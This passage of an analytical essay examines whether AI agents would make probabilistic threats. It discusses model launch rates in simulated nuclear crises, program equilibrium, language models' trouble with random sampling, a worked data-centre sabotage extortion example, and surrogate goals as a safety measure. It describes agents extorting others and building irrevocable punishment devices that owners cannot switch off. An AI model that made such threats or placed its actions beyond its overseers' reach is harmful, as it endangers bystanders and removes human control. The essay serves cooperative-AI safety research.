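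Touchent also found that language affected whether some models launched. When the two sides in his game were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English but only 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was winning easily, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. He tested the winning scenario again with the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

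In Schelling's account, a government's response to a crisis may depend on who is present when it decides. If the government relied on an AI adviser, the response might also depend on which model it used, how an official worded the question and in what language. An opponent might have reason to fear this uncertainty, but it would be a poor basis for a threat. Nobody would have chosen the level of risk, the opponent could not work it out from outside, and complying would not guarantee that the risk fell.

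## Would AI agents build random threats that others could verify?

The models in Payne's simulated crises had no way to threaten a strike with stated odds and bind themselves to the result. A software agent acting in the world might be able to do this with a software version of Schelling's black box. If the target defied the agent, a small program would draw a random number and carry out a punishment if the number fell below a published limit.

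Published work on bargaining between AI systems covers commitment, threats and randomness separately, but nobody seems to have studied random threats between AI agents directly. We can therefore only infer from related results whether agents would use them.

### What the target would need to check

The target has to believe that the device exists and can do the damage, that its odds are as stated, that nobody can override it, and that complying will stop it.

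One advantage of software over a physical box is that one agent may be able to read another's code. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and every program receives the others' source code before it acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself makes cooperation stable, because it defects against any other program.

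A threatener could likewise submit a program that does nothing if the target complies and otherwise punishes with probability π. The target could read the odds and the condition in the code, and the program would run as written. But the target can also submit a program, including one that defies regardless of the threatener's code. Tennenholtz proved that any achievable outcome can be stable if it leaves each player at least as well off as that player could guarantee against hostile opponents. Both compliance and unpunished defiance meet this condition in the threat game described earlier, so readable code can make a threat credible without determining which of the two occurs.

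Programs that compare text are also brittle. Two slightly different versions of the copy-matching program defect on each other. A threat program that recognised only one exact form of compliance might punish a target that had complied in another way.

Researchers have tried to fix this by having each program run the other instead of comparing its text. But the other program may run the first one in turn, and so on forever. In one design, the program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. With ε at 5 per cent, the chain of simulations averages about 19 levels. The randomness only ends the chain and does not act as a threat.

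Running a program is a poor way to check a lottery, because each run shows only one draw. A target would need about 3,500 runs to measure a 10 per cent chance to within one percentage point, and about 380,000 to measure a one-in-a-thousand chance to within a tenth of its size. Reading the code is quicker if the code is simple, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Even for ordinary programs, no general procedure can decide whether the output depends on private random numbers, so Cooper and colleagues' design checks only whether a program reads those numbers. A threatener who wanted others to believe in its lottery would therefore keep it in a short program separate from the language model that negotiates.

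The target must be able to learn the probability of punishment but not predict the result of the random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player gains nothing from learning that a robot plays each move a third of the time, but can win every game by predicting the robot's next move. Similarly, if a device had a 10 per cent chance of punishing defiance and the target could foresee the result, it would safely defy nine times out of ten. The device should therefore generate its random number only after the target has chosen.

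Inspection also has a cost. In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, an investor can pay to learn how often a robot deals honestly. The robot's owner then makes it honest only about 83 per cent of the time, the lowest rate at which trusting it is still profitable. At that rate the investor cannot recover the cost of inspecting, so she refuses to deal. The target of a threat would have a similar difficulty, since paying to inspect the threat is worthwhile only if it might be a bluff. A threatener with a real device would want to make the cost of inspection as low as possible.

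### What a public draw can and cannot prove

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that cryptographic coin flipping or public randomness lets outsiders check afterwards whether players kept a promise to act at random. In a simple cryptographic coin flip, each side picks a secret number and publishes a sealed version that it cannot change later. Both then reveal their numbers, and the last digit of the sum decides the result. Neither side can control the result alone, but whichever reveals second can see that it has lost and refuse to continue. The target of a threat has a strong reason to refuse if losing means it will be harmed. The threatener would do better to use a random number that an independent body publishes at a fixed time.

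Even if a fair draw shows that the threatener should carry out its threat, it may not do so, because it would still rather do nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or the fear of losing a reputation could enforce promises to act on the result. But courts do not enforce blackmail, and an agent about to ruin itself may not care much about its reputation.

The device would therefore have to act by itself, and the threatener would have to prove that nobody could stop it. This is harder with software than with Schelling's box. The owner of the computers could cut the power. Another copy of the same agent might hold the same passwords and cancel the punishment. Publishing the program would not rule these out, because the target would also need to know about every person and program with access to the machines. The threatener could hand the device to an outside party, but the target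 would then have to trust that party to let a disaster happen.

A target can verify from the code that the device will stop when it receives a signal of compliance. But it cannot tell from the code whether that signal will be accurate, especially if complying means doing something in the physical world, or whether another copy of the agent will return with the same demand the next day.

AI agents may still be better at binding themselves than governments are. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of an agent that deploys subagents bound to follow instructions others can audit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that commitments that depend on what others do can support the precise promises or threats that cooperation may need. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding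 commitments could also enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave nobody able to intervene when the stakes are high.

### Can language models keep to stated odds?

An agent built on a language model could not simply provide the randomness itself. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A with a 70 per cent chance and B with a 30 per cent chance. It answered A in all 200 trials, though it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of trials. In all three model families they compared, the versions trained to follow instructions were worse at random sampling than those without that training.

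Models also did poorly in other tests of randomness. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 sampling tasks and checked whether 100 answers to each were consistent with the correct distribution. The best model passed about a third of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 15 per cent. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models including GPT-5 could work out the right random strategy for a game but did not carry it out.

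*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports the closest test to a fractional threat. Six models were told to choose one of two letters with a stated probability between 1 and 99 per cent. When the odds were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 answers. An agent that always chose the likelier option would never carry out a threat with a 10 per cent chance of punishment, and would always carry out one with a two-in-three chance.

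Showing the models their earlier choices created a different problem. When the stated probability was one in three, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences. Random choice would have produced that count in about 12. A target that kept count could work out when it was safe to defy the threat.

Access to a random number generator solved most of this problem. The three commercial models then chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 answers each, against an expected 166. But Foster left the final choice to the model, which amounts to an off switch because the model could ignore the number. The models also had nothing to lose by following it.

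The models were less consistent in a game whose prompt described prizes. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 per cent of its decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7 per cent when one of its own possible prizes was larger. Haiku drew one in nearly every decision. Foster did not test the strongest models of 2026, and nobody in these studies asked a model to punish anyone. The results show that a model with a random number generator can follow stated odds, but they do not show that it would carry out a ruinous punishment if the draw required it.

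Training might reduce the need for a random number generator. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Sample What You Say* that a small model gave heads a 67.8 per cent chance when told to make it 0.5 per cent. Training cut this to 4.1 per cent, still about eight times the requested chance. A threatener whose punishment would be ruinous could not tolerate that error when an ordinary generator would avoid it.

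### A case in which a lottery helps

Suppose two companies share a data centre, and each lets an AI agent manage its side. One agent demands computing time worth $1 million to each company. Its only means of pressure is to wreck the cooling system, which would cost each company $20 million and cannot be done partially. There is a one-in-ten chance that the other company cannot comply, perhaps because its agent lacks the authority.

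Complying costs the target $1 million, so the threat works on a target that is free to comply if the chance of punishment is above 5 per cent. Let the threatener choose 6 per cent. In millions of dollars, its average result is then

```
Certain punishment:   0.9 × 1  −  0.1 × 20         =  −1.10
6 per cent chance:    0.9 × 1  −  0.1 × 0.06 × 20  =  +0.78
```

Without a threat it would get nothing. It does worse than that by threatening certain punishment and better by threatening the lottery, which also reduces the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

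The lottery helps here for the reasons Schelling gave: the punishment comes in one piece, and some threats fail whatever their size. But it works only if the target believes the device is real. If the target thinks that is only 70 per cent likely, it treats a stated risk of 6 per cent as 4.2 per cent and defies the threat. The threatener then runs the full 6 per cent risk without deterring the target, an average loss of $1.2 million. The threatener could make up for the doubt by raising the stated risk to just above 7.1 per cent. But if the target thinks the device is less than 5 per cent likely to be real, no stated risk is high enough to deter it.

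### A case in which it does not

Now suppose that the threatener can also slow the cooling system down, which would cost each company $1.2 million. If it threatens to do this for certain, its average result is

```
0.9 × 1  −  0.1 × 1.2  =  +0.78
```

This equals the lottery's expected value. Like the fine in Schelling's comparison, the smaller punishment deters equally well without a random draw, and it can't wreck the data centre. The threatener also has less reason to back out of it, so the threat is easier to believe.

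AI agents may often be able to threaten a smaller punishment instead of a chance of a large one. They can withhold money, computing time or access in almost any amount, so they would need lotteries only for harms that can't be divided, such as destroying a system or starting a war.

Better commitment also reduces the value of chance. Schelling's threatener needed a small risk partly because nobody would believe that he had bound himself to a certain disaster. If an agent could prove that it had done so, the lottery's only remaining advantage would be a smaller expected loss when the threat fails. In the data-centre example, if reading each other's code cut the failure rate from one in ten to one in a thousand, the lottery would be worth only about $19,000 more than the certain threat, which might not cover the cost of building the device and proving that it works. But code reading would have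 to remove almost every cause of failure, and it cannot help when the target is unable to comply.

### Targets that refuse and agents that commit together

A target can also bind itself in advance to ignore threats, much as the father in Parfit's robbery did with his drug. Refusing is cheaper when the threat is a lottery than when punishment is certain. In the data-centre example, refusing a threat with a 6 per cent chance of punishment costs the target $1.2 million on average, only $200,000 more than complying. If refusing once would end the demands, a target that expects just one more of the same size has reason to refuse. If punishment were certain, refusing would cost $20 million, and the target would have to expect more than 20 demands in total to justify it. The smallest threat that works for a single demand may therefore be too small against a target that cares about its reputation.

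Lotteries may also lead to more threats. When punishment is certain, the agent in the example gains from making threats only if fewer than about 5 per cent of them fail, but the lottery raises that limit to about 45 per cent. It could then gain by threatening many targets that it would otherwise have left alone. Each failed threat would do less harm on average, but there might be many more of them.

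Two agents may also commit at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If verifying each other's actions takes time, both may lock in the demand before learning that the demands are incompatible. An agent could promise to drop its demand if the other had already made one, but the other could exploit this by demanding more. Each may therefore prefer a commitment that it cannot revoke.

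Chance would make such a collision less dangerous only if each device drew once. Two devices with a 6 per cent chance each would cause a disaster about 12 per cent of the time, whereas two certain threats would always cause one. Suppose instead that the devices drew again every day until the other side complied, like Schelling's box. Neither agent could comply, because both would have bound themselves not to, so the draws would continue and the chance of disaster would pass one half on the sixth day.

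Agents could avoid this by agreeing on a lottery beforehand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries that both claim a newly navigable seaway. If both send their navies, they fight and each loses 10. If both rely on diplomacy, they share control and each gains 2. The countries could agree in advance what each combination of moves would lead to, then write down their moves. If both wrote "navy", a public draw would decide between war and shared control. The paper gives war a five-in-eight chance, although its rule for scaling the payoffs implies one in two. The other combinations would also lead to better results than they would without the agreement, so neither country has a reason to choose differently.

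This is the closest published idea to a random threat, and the draw makes failed bargaining less destructive. But both sides must agree to it in advance, and each must keep its word even if it would have preferred a different result.

### When the punishment is suffering on a vast scale

Some researchers worry that future AI systems might threaten to cause suffering instead of physical destruction. They call a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an "s-risk". Baumann argues in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that agents which threaten to harm others, through extortion or in an escalating conflict, are an important source of s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in a post on its work on multi-agent systems that s-risks in which agents cause suffering deliberately are among the largest in expectation. This judgement is about systems that do not exist yet, so no past events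 can test it.

An agent would have little reason to use a lottery for such a threat. Schelling's threatener keeps the odds low because he would suffer in the disaster too. An agent that threatened to make other beings suffer might lose nothing except the resources needed to carry out the threat. If it didn't care about the victims, a guaranteed punishment would be only slightly worse for it than a random one, and more frightening. An agent that wanted a milder threat could also threaten to harm fewer beings or for less time, so it would not need chance.

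If an agent used a lottery anyway, the threat could still do harm at low odds. Suppose the target regards the punishment as a million times worse than giving way. A chance just above one in a million is then enough to make it comply, so each threat looks safe on its own. After 100,000 failed threats, though, the chance that the punishment has happened at least once is nearly 10 per cent.

The victims may also lose far more than the target's choice reflects. If the target gives their suffering a hundredth of the weight they would give it themselves, a lottery just strong enough to make the target concede must threaten them with an average harm 100 times the size of the concession. They face that harm whenever the threat fails. Like the bystanders to a nuclear war, they bear losses that the threatener leaves out of its calculations.

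### Making a failed threat harmless

The main proposal for reducing this danger is to redirect threats toward a surrogate goal, an extra goal that the agent's owner doesn't otherwise care about. The agent treats threats against this goal as seriously as threats against the owner's real interests. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, which Baumann developed in a blog post the following year.

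*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

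A surrogate goal removes most of the harm a threat would do, rather than making that harm less likely as a lottery does. Alice could then carry out her threat every time without hurting anyone but herself. She might still prefer a lottery, to save money when her threats fail, but Bob would have no reason to care whether she used one.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. Telling a model to treat the two alike worked poorly. They got much better results with a three-step method, using separate prompts to have the model check whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and respond to the rewritten version without mentioning surrogate goals. Training the model further worked about as well as the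 three-step method but had more side effects. When money was in danger of burning for reasons unrelated to any threat, the trained models changed their choices by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-step method.

The experiment used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and it tested only the target. No agent had to decide whether to threaten the surrogate goal or the real one. Alice would switch to threatening the surrogate goal only if she believed that Bob's agent really cared about the burning money, and Bob has an obvious reason to pretend that it does. The target would therefore have to prove that it cares, whereas with random threats the threatener has to supply the proof. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

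A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In another kind, agents agree to bargain as before but to replace the worst result with a milder one if they fail to reach a deal. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80 per cent. Under such an agreement, both would try to seize power, but the second would not set off a doomsday device, as it otherwise would. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which agents that can make their decisions depend on each other's inner workings would choose to bargain in this way.

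The agenda identifies a weakness that lotteries with less harmful outcomes share. If conflict becomes less harmful, agents may demand more, and others may then refuse to take part. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or the people overseeing them might rule out the option by mistake. An agent that had already installed an irrevocable random device would have ruled it out.
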